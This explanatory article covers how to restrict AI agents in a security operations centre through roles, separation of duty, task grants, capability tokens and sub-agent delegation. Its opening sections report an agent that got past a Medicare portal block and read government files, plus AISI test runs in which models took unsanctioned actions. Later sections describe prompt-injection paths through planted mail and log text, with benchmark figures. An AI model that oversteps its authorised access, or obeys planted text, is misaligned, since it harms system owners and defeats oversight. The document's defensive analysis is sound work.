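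Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on government emails that a minister tabled in parliament in November. It reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. On the Medicare portal, it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company's first email to the government reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but Anews lists credentials among the things that OpenAI later said the agent had accessed.

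Members of the public may look up published statistics on the portal, but Services Australia, which runs it, had not given the agent permission to open the files behind them. OpenAI had no authority over those files, so it could not give that permission either. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Unlike the payroll query, opening the files also broke an access rule. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

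Nobody stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing past runs and told Services Australia on 10 September. The government is investigating why its own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A correct figure for spending on skin medicines would not have revealed how the agent had looked for it. Zhou and Zhang note that completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within its authority. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they succeed.

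Such incidents may be rare but still affect many organisations. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about unintended actions by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. These figures don't give a rate, because one run could affect several organisations and OpenAI may not have found every case.

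### How a SOC differs from these tests

AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, and it had set the agents a difficult task. OpenAI's agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. A SOC would normally use a commercial model with its safeguards on, and give it defensive work. An agent that triages alerts can also leave a difficult one for an analyst without failing at its task. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

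In other ways, a SOC is the riskier setting. The Medicare agent had to get past a block to reach the non-public files, whereas the company's agent already has a valid login to four systems. If it oversteps, there might be no break-in to detect. The finance employee's mailbox may also contain text that the intruder wrote to mislead the agent. Neither AISI nor OpenAI reports that an outsider misled its agents.

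Obstacles are common in both settings. AISI sees good reason to think near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. A SOC agent that must give a verdict on every alert will sometimes lack the log it needs and may then search where it shouldn't. The company can reduce that pressure by accepting "not enough evidence" as an answer.

### A fault of the model or of the permissions?

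People disagree about who or what is to blame for such incidents. Some see a fault in the model, which should have treated deceiving a stranger or opening a government's internal files as outside its task. Others blame the people who gave an agent open internet access or a broad login and relied on it not to misuse that access.

A statement from OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, supports the first view. The company describes an earlier incident as misalignment, the field's term for AI systems acting in ways people did not intend. It also says it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

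AISI's figures provide stronger evidence. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. All the agents had internet access, so access alone can't explain the difference. Some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The outcome therefore depended on the model, though the other models may have been less capable rather than more restrained.

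Those who blame the permissions reject the idea that an agent "goes rogue". After the Hugging Face attack, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objected in comments published by Scimex that the phrase suggests the system developed a mind or motive of its own, which in his view did not happen. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, arguing that nobody should make an agent responsible for containing itself.

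This view has the better record on prevention. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave its agents stored copies of web pages instead. If that block had been in place and working in June, the agent could not have reached the Medicare portal, however persistent it was. AISI also concluded that good containment should not depend on a model obeying its limits, and it is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

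However, permissions can fail or be too coarse. The Medicare portal denied the agent access, but the agent still got in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That is reasonable advice, though awkward coming from the company whose agent breached the portal. A SOC agent also needs some dangerous permissions to be useful. If it is allowed to disable any account during an attack, only its judgement prevents it from disabling the wrong one.

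The model therefore seems to be part of the cause, at least in the AISI runs. A company that buys a model usually can't retrain it, and can't reliably predict how it will behave when a system refuses a request, but the company can limit the agent to the account and laptop named in the alert.

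## Role-based access control applied to agents

Many companies limit what their employees can access by giving them roles, and the simplest way to limit an agent is to give it a role too. A role is a named set of permissions that users or programs receive because of their function, such as "payroll clerk" or "tier 1 analyst". This method, called role-based access control (RBAC), is much older than language models. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave an early formal description of it.

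At the time, the usual method outside the military let users decide who else could open the files they controlled. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that employees often don't own the information they work with. A hospital may let a doctor prescribe medicine, but the doctor can't pass that power to a nurse. Under RBAC, administrators decide what each role may do and who holds it, and users can't give their permissions to anyone else. This restriction suits agents because nobody can trick an agent into granting access that it has no power to grant.

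### Users, roles and sessions

In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 model, a user needs an active role to do anything beyond logging in. An administrator must have authorised the user for that role, and the role for that action. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a company can add further limits. For example, a trainee supervisor has the supervisor's role but may use only part of it. A company could limit a new agent in the same way for its first months.

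*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes the model with four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). The user assignment relation, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users have which roles, and the permission assignment relation, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions belong to which roles. Both relations are many-to-many. The paper treats users as people for simplicity, but notes that the concept could include "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots".

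A session is a period of work in which a user has switched on some of her roles. Her effective permissions in session s are the union of the permissions of every active role:

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

If an analyst has the investigator and administrator roles but has activated only the first, she can read logs but can't create accounts. To find out everything she could ever do, an auditor has to combine the permissions of all her roles, active or not.

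Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it. In Sandhu and colleagues' hospital example, a physician inherits the permissions of a health-care provider. Inheritance saves administrators from listing common permissions separately for each role. But it also makes it easy to give an agent too much access, because the permissions assigned directly to a senior role don't include the ones it inherits.

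Roles were originally attractive because they reduced administrative work. Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn, in *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference Implementation Within a Corporate Intranet*, count the links an administrator has to maintain. Giving 50 analysts the same seven permissions directly takes 50 × 7 = 350 links, but using a role takes only 50 + 7 = 57. For a single agent with seven permissions, a role takes eight links instead of seven, so it saves no work. The reason to give one agent a role is therefore the limits administrators can attach to roles.

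### Separation of duty

The most useful of these limits is separation of duty, which prevents any one person from completing a sensitive task alone. In the standard example, one employee initiates a payment and another authorises it. A static rule bars anyone from having both roles, while a dynamic rule lets people have both but restricts how they use them.

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) expresses each separation-of-duty rule as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. Under a static rule, no user may have n or more of the roles in rs. Under a dynamic rule, no session may have n or more of them active. According to NIST, the model became an American national standard on 11 February 2004.

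The formal dynamic rule covers only one session at a time, so a user could open two sessions and switch on a different role in each. This matters for agents because software can easily run many sessions at once, which a person might find awkward. The 1992 paper describes a dynamic rule that closes this gap by letting people have both roles but not authorise a payment they initiated themselves. To apply it, the system has to check who made each request as well as which role the approver is using.

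### Four roles for one alert

The finance employee's company runs its agent under one service account with seven permissions. It could instead divide the work into four roles and give the agent only three.

| Role | Who has it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The agent | Read the SIEM, the mail system, the identity system and the EDR tool |
| Case writer | The agent | Add notes and evidence to a case, and suggest a classification for the alert |
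| Containment proposer | The agent | Submit a request that names one action, one account or laptop, and a reason |
| Executor | A conventional program | Disable an account or isolate a laptop after an analyst approves the request |

Analysts keep the power to approve requests and close alerts. A static rule, ({containment proposer, executor}, 2), stops any principal from holding both roles, and a similar rule keeps the agent from becoming an approver. If analysts sometimes want to propose containment themselves, the 1992 dynamic rule works better because it lets an analyst both propose and approve, as long as someone else approves her proposals.

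In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends much the same split. It advises companies to use separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for fixing problems, and to require extra approval for high-impact actions such as deletion or changes to privileges. It also recommends designing roles around small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", rather than around teams. Microsoft says trouble often starts with an agent that has a broad "Reader" role. Its job grows to include fixing what it finds, and the team grants it more access without redesigning the role.

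### What the four roles prevent

The new roles stop some harmful sequences but not others. In the table, "impossible" means impossible for an intruder who hasn't also taken over the executor or an analyst's account.

| Harmful sequence | One service account | Four roles |
|---|---|---|
| A planted message leads the agent to disable the chief executive's account | Possible | Impossible unless an analyst approves the request |
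| A planted log entry leads the agent to close the alert about the intruder | Possible | Impossible |
| A thief uses the agent's stolen token to isolate every laptop | Possible | Impossible unless an analyst approves the requests |
| A thief uses the agent's stolen token to read everyone's mail | Possible | Possible |
| The agent reads the chief executive's mail while investigating the finance employee | Possible | Possible |
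| Planted text puts a false explanation in the case notes, and an analyst closes the alert | Possible | Possible |

The agent used to have twelve paths from something it could read to something it could change. With the four roles, none of those paths lets it close an alert, disable an account or isolate a laptop unless a person decides to. This has a major drawback, because analysts now have to close every false alarm themselves, and the company bought the agent largely to save them that work. If the company lets the case writer close alerts again, four of the twelve paths return, including the one the intruder would most like to use.

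The last row of the table shows a limit of RBAC. A role can allow the agent to read mail and write notes, but it can't make the permission to write depend on what happened while the agent was reading. Sandhu and colleagues place control over sequences of operations outside RBAC's scope and suggest building it on top. A dynamic rule that bars the agent from investigating and writing notes in the same session wouldn't help much, because the case writer still needs the investigator's findings, which can contain the intruder's text.

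The company could also give the investigator and proposer roles to two different agents. This would limit what a thief could do with either agent's token, but it would protect less against planted text, because separation of duty relies on the people involved being independent. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues recommend choosing individuals with different skills or divergent interests. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation breaks down if one person has two user identifiers. Two agents running on the same model are close to that case. They have separate names in the identity system but probably share weaknesses, so a message that misleads one may well mislead the other. A conventional program is a better executor because it doesn't read the evidence.

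The analyst who approves a request reads the evidence, often through the agent's summary. If everything she knows about the case comes from what the agent wrote, her approval is only partly independent.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The table assigns roles to "the agent", but the company still has to decide which identity the agent uses when it logs in. Microsoft observes that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture of both. This choice determines who is accountable for an action and whose permissions limit it.

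If the agent has its own identity, the logs show which actions were the agent's, and the company can shut the agent off without locking out an employee. But the target system checks only the agent's permissions, so a junior analyst can still use the agent to learn what is in the chief executive's mail.

If the agent borrows the analyst's identity, it can reach everything she can and nothing more, which is still a lot if she is a senior administrator. The logs also no longer show which actions were hers and which were the agent's. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) summarises a Palo Alto Networks survey in which 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. In the same survey, 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did. The survey covered cloud software development and doesn't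 show that shared identities caused these failures, though they would make any reconstruction harder.

Current products support both arrangements, and Microsoft lets its customers choose. Palo Alto Networks limits an agent's permissions to those of the user who built it. This is sensible, but it may not stop a junior analyst from exceeding their own permissions by querying an agent that a senior colleague built.

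The third option is to identify both the agent and the user. OpenAI describes a task token bound to the agent's runtime (its running software) and to the user or system that started the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. If those credentials still carry both identities, the mail system can check the agent's permissions and the analyst's before it opens a mailbox, and record both names. Microsoft asks for logs that include the agent, the role it used, the resource, the action and the user on whose behalf it acted.

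### Union or intersection

When a request carries both an analyst's identity and an agent's, the company needs a rule for combining their permissions. In ordinary RBAC, a user's permissions are the union of those in her active roles, which is reasonable because administrators chose to give all of those roles to the same person. But no administrator decided that the analyst and the agent should share permissions, and taking the union would let each use whatever the other has.

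The safer rule is to allow only what appears in all three of the agent's role, the user's permissions and the task grant:

effective permissions = agent's role ∩ user's permissions ∩ task grant

This rule follows the logic Sandhu and colleagues apply when RBAC operates alongside other access policies, where the system allows a request only if every policy permits it. The RBAC papers don't propose the rule for agents.

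Suppose a junior analyst can read ordinary employees' mail and close alerts, but can't read executives' mail. To investigate the finance employee's account, she tells the agent to read that employee's mail, to read the chief executive's mail because the intruder was interested in invoices the chief executive had approved, and to close the alert if it is false.

| Request | Agent's role | Junior analyst | Task grant | Union | Intersection |
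|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the finance employee's mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the chief executive's mail | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed | Refused |
| Close the alert | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Refused |
| Read a marketing employee's mail | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Refused |

Under the union, the analyst can use the agent's access to learn what is in the chief executive's mail. The agent can also use her permission to close the alert, which defeats the purpose of the four roles. The grant column shows what she asked for, but she can't grant access to mail she isn't entitled to read, and the intersection enforces that. Each of the three refusals comes from a different column, so removing any one check would allow one of these requests.

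A company can end up with something like the union without deliberately choosing it. If the agent acts under its own identity and takes requests from anyone in the SOC, every analyst has her own permissions plus whatever she can get the agent to do for her.

Many alerts arrive at night and start the agent without a user, so there are no user permissions to include in the intersection. The company could name the head of the SOC as the user for these tasks, but her permissions may be so wide that checking against them would exclude almost nothing. Nearly all the limits would then have to come from the agent's role and the task grant.

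The rule can also be too strict. The junior analyst may need to know whether the intruder's message reached the chief executive, even though she has no right to open his mailbox. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's paper offers a way around this by building roles from transactions, each of which ties a procedure to the data it uses. A bank teller who records deposits and a supervisor who corrects them need the same read and write access to the same files, but each may run only the procedure for their own job. Similarly, the company could give both the analyst and the agent a tool that reports only whether a given message arrived.

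The intersection also does not control what happens to information after the agent has read it. If a senior analyst's task lets the agent read the chief executive's mail, the agent may copy a passage into the case notes. The junior analyst can then read it there, even though every check worked correctly. To prevent this, the company would also have to restrict who can read the notes.

### Temporary elevation

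The agent doesn't need all its permissions all the time. Sandhu and colleagues point out that a user with a powerful role can keep it switched off except when it's needed. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues describe a related aim, "timely revocation of trust", which means that permissions shouldn't outlast the work that requires them.

Microsoft recommends applying this to agents through what it calls just-in-time elevation. The agent has a minimal standing role and keeps one stable identity so that the company can track it and shut it down. When a task requires more access, the agent gets a stronger role, a short-lived token or approval for a single action, then automatically returns to its standing role. The return needs to be automatic because, as Microsoft warns, temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

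In the running example, the standing role might let the agent read alerts and recent logins. When the password-spray alert arrives, the investigator role switches on for 15 minutes and lets the agent read mail and laptop records. A timer should return the agent to the standing role, because a manipulated or confused agent might never report that it had finished.

In Sandhu and colleagues' basic model, users choose which of their roles to activate. An agent with that freedom would effectively have its strongest role all the time, since a planted message could persuade it to activate that role. Something outside the agent, such as an analyst or a rule tied to the alert, therefore has to make the choice.

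How much this helps depends on the threat. If the company has 20 alerts a day and investigates them one after another, the stronger role is active for 20 × 15 = 300 minutes, or about a fifth of the day. A thief who steals the agent's credentials at a random moment will probably get only the standing role. But if an intruder plants text in the finance employee's mailbox, his break-in triggers the alert, so the agent has the stronger role when it reads the text.

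If each alert triggers 15 minutes of elevated access, 96 alerts a day are enough to keep the temporary role active for all 24 hours. Elevation would still be worth having if each period covered only the account and laptop in the alert, because the agent could then never read everyone's mail at once, but that requires permissions narrower than a role.

The company also has more to do after switching off the role. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so the company has to stop the task and cancel the credential. An account that the agent disabled while it had elevated access would also stay disabled, so OpenAI advises reviewing any lasting effects when temporary authority expires.

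### How companies limit agents in practice

Few companies seem to work this way. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take some actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor, but it was probably Illumio, whose vice-president of industry strategy, Raghu Nandakumara, comments on the findings. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between computers, so it benefits when companies worry about what agents can reach.

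Most survey respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least chosen option. Guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top, as did human oversight and containment from outside. Since respondents could name only two controls, companies that didn't choose permission lists may still have them. The result suggests that many companies treat such lists as secondary, even though a list enforced outside the agent still works when the agent ignores its instructions.

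According to Nandakumara, companies put off restricting a new agent because it is hard to say what the agent should be allowed to do, and because nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has just become useful. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but in his experience "that day rarely comes".

The 70% figure covers a single year's change and could include quite minor decisions. Only about three in ten organisations in the same survey would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without human review. Darktrace, which sells AI security software, reports a lower figure for SOCs, where 14% of security professionals let AI take remediation actions independently and 70% require human approval. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but together they suggest that SOCs are more cautious with agents than companies are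 in general.

Companies also seem to overestimate how well they have limited their agents. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 33% actually gave agents the least access necessary, so at least 61% were confident without having done so. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that the research firm EMA surveyed 202 respondents on behalf of Cequence, which sells protection for agents. The exact percentages are best read with some caution, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

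Nandakumara suggests that companies with agents already running start with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm them most, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those actions, systems and data. For the finance employee's company, the actions are reading evidence, adding to the case and requesting containment. The data is harder to specify in advance because nobody knows whose mailbox the next alert will involve.

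## Permissions narrower than a role: tasks, attributes and delegation

A role that includes the permission to disable accounts can be used to disable any account, including the chief executive's. The company's investigator role also has to cover every mailbox, because the next alert could involve any of them.

### Role explosion

Administrators who want to narrow this with roles alone have to create more of them. If the company has 500 employees, a separate role for disabling each account makes 500 roles, and doing the same for mailboxes and laptops brings the total to 1,500. Security engineers call this growth role explosion. None of these roles would lapse after an hour or after one use. The company could instead create one role per alert and delete it afterwards, but 20 alerts a day would mean 7,300 roles a year. Such a role is effectively a task grant, because it no longer describes a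 function.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, trace the difficulty to the fact that agents get their work as sentences, such as a request to comment on issue 745 in a software project. For that request, the agent needs permission only to open the issue and write in its comment box, and nobody could have known this before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions the agent needs change again.

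Roles are still useful as an upper bound. Under the intersection rule, a narrow grant can only give the agent permissions its role already contains. If an analyst writes a grant carelessly, or an intruder influences it, the agent still can't reset passwords, because none of its roles includes that permission. An auditor can also review four roles in an afternoon, which nobody could do with 7,300 grants.

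*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. An agent with a tool for disabling accounts could therefore disable any account, unless the developer adds a check or the identity system blocks the request.

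### One rule in three forms

Suppose an analyst reads the password-spray alert at 09:00 and gives an advance approval that lets the executor disable the finance employee's account if the agent finds an intruder in it and asks for the account to be disabled. The approval can be used once, within 60 minutes, and only if the account does not belong to an administrator.

The company could write this as an attribute-based rule, which allows or denies each request based on properties of the requester, the target and the circumstances. It could also record a task grant, or issue a capability token, a signed piece of data that authorises whoever presents it. The token is a newer mechanism similar to the capability that Hardy proposed for the compiler in his "confused deputy" example.

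| Condition | Attribute-based rule | Task grant | Capability token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable this one account | action = disable, and target = the account named in the alert | Disable the finance employee's account | action: disable; account: 20418 |
| Not an administrator | target.is_administrator = false | Only if she is not an administrator at the time | condition: not_administrator |
| Once | earlier disablings in this case = 0 | Number of uses: 1 | token ID: 7f3a; uses: 1 |
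| Within 60 minutes | current time − approval time ≤ 60 minutes | Valid from 09:00 to 10:00 | expires: 10:00 |

The attribute-based rule doesn't name an employee, so the company writes it once and it replaces all 500 roles for disabling accounts. But the rule works only if the attributes are correct. If the agent's case writer role also let it edit the field that names the account, the agent could choose which account to disable and the rule would allow it.

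The grant is easier to audit because it can record who gave it and why, but some system has to look it up for every request. A token can carry most of this information, so the identity system can check the signature and expiry time without querying another system. Two of the conditions are harder to enforce with a token. The finance employee might become an administrator at 09:20, so a check made when the token was issued isn't enough. And because anyone can copy data, the identity system can enforce "once" only if it remembers which token IDs it has already accepted.

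### Who writes the limits

Somebody or something has to write the limits for each task, and four research systems divide this work differently.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares the name and arguments of every tool call with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the first rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. As the agent learns more, the model may propose new rules. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules allow only calls that the current rules already allow. If so, the change takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval.

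In the running example, the first policy might allow the agent to disable only the finance employee's account. A planted message could cause the model to add the chief executive's account, but the solver would classify the change as an expansion regardless of the message's content, and an analyst could refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these main tests, both the agent and the policy writer ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

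To imitate a careless user, the researchers set Progent to approve every policy expansion automatically. This made the test harder, but it also meant the solver never stopped anything, so the results mostly measure how well the model wrote the rules. The first policy, with no later updates, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates were expansions that needed approval. On AgentDojo, the researchers also allowed the agent to use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so those results give little evidence of whether Progent would keep an agent out of the chief executive's mail.

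Newer models resist more of the attacks in these benchmarks on their own, which leaves fewer for such a defence to block. With Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test of a different access-control system on AgentDojo's banking tasks, run in July 2026 with 20 trials per condition. Two current models resisted every attack without any defence. The system's strict list of allowed calls blocked seven calls that the attacker had wanted, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

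That doesn't make such limits unnecessary, since the test used one standard attack, and Pasquini and colleagues found that false explanations worked where standard injection texts failed. But narrow rules also leave a gap for attacks that stay within what the task requires, which Shi and colleagues exclude. For example, a false log entry that persuades the agent to disable the finance employee's own account needs no permissions beyond those the task already has.

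MiniScope replaces the model's judgement with a calculation. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish, each of which permits a fixed list of operations. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope selects the set of scopes that covers the plan at the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one selected scope covers each planned operation

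Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost is the number of operations the scope permits. Suppose a plan involves reading messages and mailbox rules. Two narrow scopes that permit 12 and 4 operations have a total cost of 16, so MiniScope selects them instead of a single broad scope that permits 50. The user then refuses the selection or approves it once, for the session or permanently.

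The researchers asked language models to make the same selection for invented requests to ten real applications. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, made the best selection in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. It also revealed excess permissions in six connectors that link ChatGPT or Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations could change or delete mail, although the interface mentioned only reading it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

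Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, because a scope with one destructive operation scores lower than a scope with ten harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures. A deeper problem is that there may be no single least privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be sufficient and minimal when neither contains the other. For example, one might give full access to a single mailbox, while another shows only the subject lines in every mailbox. MiniScope also works at the level of scopes, so it can't limit the agent to one employee's account.

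In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), permissions apply to resources. Each application arranges its resources in a hierarchy and supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs, and users grant those permissions. To disable the finance employee's account, an agent might need permission for the action "disable" on Department(finance)::Account(20418). A permission on the whole department would cover every account in it. The same permission applies whether the agent calls the identity system directly or clicks through its web page, where AC4A hides the parts the agent may not use. In Progent, by contrast, a second tool that disables accounts would need its own rule.

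The evidence for AC4A consists of two demonstrations with GPT-5.4-mini, one using a game of tic-tac-toe and one using a flight booking. In both, the researchers deliberately triggered forbidden requests, and AC4A blocked them. The researchers report no success rates. They consider the mapping from calls to permissions the biggest practical limitation, because people have to write and maintain it, and AC4A can't detect mistakes in it.

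In *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), operators write attribute-based rules in a rule language or by filling in forms. Each rule allows a tool call, denies it or sends it for review. A rule can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the target address and earlier events in the session. A SOC could use the session history to require an analyst to review every containment request once the agent has opened an external email. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unclear how well such rules work or how much effort they take.

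Of these four systems, none clearly covers all the conditions in the analyst's approval as its researchers describe it:

| System | Who sets the limits | One named account | Once | Within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, with approval for expansions | Yes | Only if a later update removes the permission | No |
| MiniScope | A calculation, with the user's approval | No | Yes | No, but access can end with the session |
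| AC4A | The user, through the application's mapping | Yes | No | No, it lasts until someone removes it |
| AgentGuard | Whoever configures the policies | Yes | Probably, through the session history | Not described |

The systems' results are not a sound basis for ranking them, because only Progent's tests measured attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege, and proposes counting wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. For a SOC, wrongly refused requests may matter most, since analysts who lose an hour to them during an attack will be tempted to widen the agent's permissions.

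### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

MiniScope finds the smallest permissions for the plan it receives, but the plan itself may be needlessly intrusive. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan that satisfies

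π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Suppose the agent has to find out whom the intruder emailed from the finance employee's account. It could read her mailbox to see whom she usually emails, then search those colleagues' mailboxes for suspicious messages. Or it could list everything her account sent after the first suspicious login, using the mail system's delivery log, which records the sender, recipient and time of every message.

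| Permission to read | Mailbox search, π₁ | Delivery log, π₂ | In the grant G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her login records | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Her mailbox rules | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| The delivery log for her account | Not needed | Needed | Yes |
| Messages in her mailbox | Needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Messages in colleagues' mailboxes | Needed | Not needed | No |

A(π₂) lies within G, but A(π₁) doesn't because it includes the colleagues' mail. If the agent submitted only the mailbox search, a perfect calculation of its permissions would still include that mail, and every item in the request would be necessary for the plan. The analyst might approve it without realising that a less intrusive plan would have answered the question.

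The permissions the agent needs also depend on the quality threshold. If the company also wants to know what the intruder asked people to pay, the delivery log isn't enough, because it doesn't contain the text of the messages. The agent could then read the sent messages in the finance employee's mailbox, which the grant covers. If the intruder deleted them, no plan within G will work, and the agent has to request more access. That request can still be narrow, such as for the recipients' copies of messages sent from her account that morning.

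Some plans are hard to compare. To examine a suspicious attachment, an agent could search other employees' laptops for the same file, which exposes more internal data to the agent, or send the attachment to an outside analysis service, which discloses a company document to another firm. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such alternatives with their trade-offs instead of reducing them to a single score.

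There is also a circular problem, because an agent may need access to find out which plans exist. Zhou and Zhang propose granting access in stages, so that the agent first gets limited access to explore and must request anything more separately. In a SOC, the first stage could cover the alert, recent logins and the delivery log, since none of these includes the text of anyone's mail. They can still contain text from an attacker, who could use it to manipulate the agent's choice of plan, but the grant limits the consequences.

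### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent may hand parts of its task to sub-agents, such as one that reads mail and one that examines laptops. If each got a copy of the main agent's credentials, a message could mislead the mail reader into isolating a laptop. Each sub-agent should therefore have fewer permissions than the main agent. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a sub-agent's scope is the intersection of all the scopes above it in the chain, so delegation can remove permissions but not add them.

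Some tokens enforce this cryptographically. With a type of token called a macaroon, any holder can add a restriction without going back to the issuer. The holder feeds the old signature and the new restriction into a one-way function, which produces a new signature:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

The holder passes on the token with only the new signature. The recipient can't compute the old signature from the new one, so it can't remove the restriction, but it can add others. The issuer knows the original key and can recompute the whole chain to check the token. The main agent might start with a token for reading the finance employee's mailbox until 10:00, and give the mail reader one that covers only her mailbox rules and expires at 09:30.

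This guarantees that authority never grows along the chain, but the main agent could still pass on everything it has. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system in which an agent that delegates a task also proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get. The proposal may be too generous if a planted message has misled the agent, so the system sets a ceiling for the whole task before the agent sees any project files or tool output. The company could likewise set a ceiling based on the alert before anyone opens the mailbox.

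### Two agents and a limit of one

Narrowing works for limits on what an agent may touch, but it fails for limits on how often the agent may act. Suppose the main agent gives both sub-agents a copy of the token that allows one disabling of the finance employee's account. The mail reader finds the suspicious rule and has the account disabled. The employee phones to say that she created the rule herself and was logging in while on holiday, so an analyst re-enables the account. The laptop examiner, still working, then finds an unfamiliar program and uses its own copy of the token to have the account disabled again.

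Each sub-agent used its permission once, and neither token allowed more than the original, but together they disabled the account twice under a grant that allowed it once. If n sub-agents each receive a copy of a permission limited to k uses, they can use it n × k times in total. Zhou and Zhang make the same point with two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one item for a task that needs only one.

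A shared counter can enforce the limit reliably only if the system checks the remaining limit and reserves part of it in one indivisible step. If checking and updating are separate steps, both sub-agents might read "1 use left" before either has changed the number, and both would go ahead. According to Zhou and Zhang, the guarantee in *Bounded Agents* for several agents working together assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

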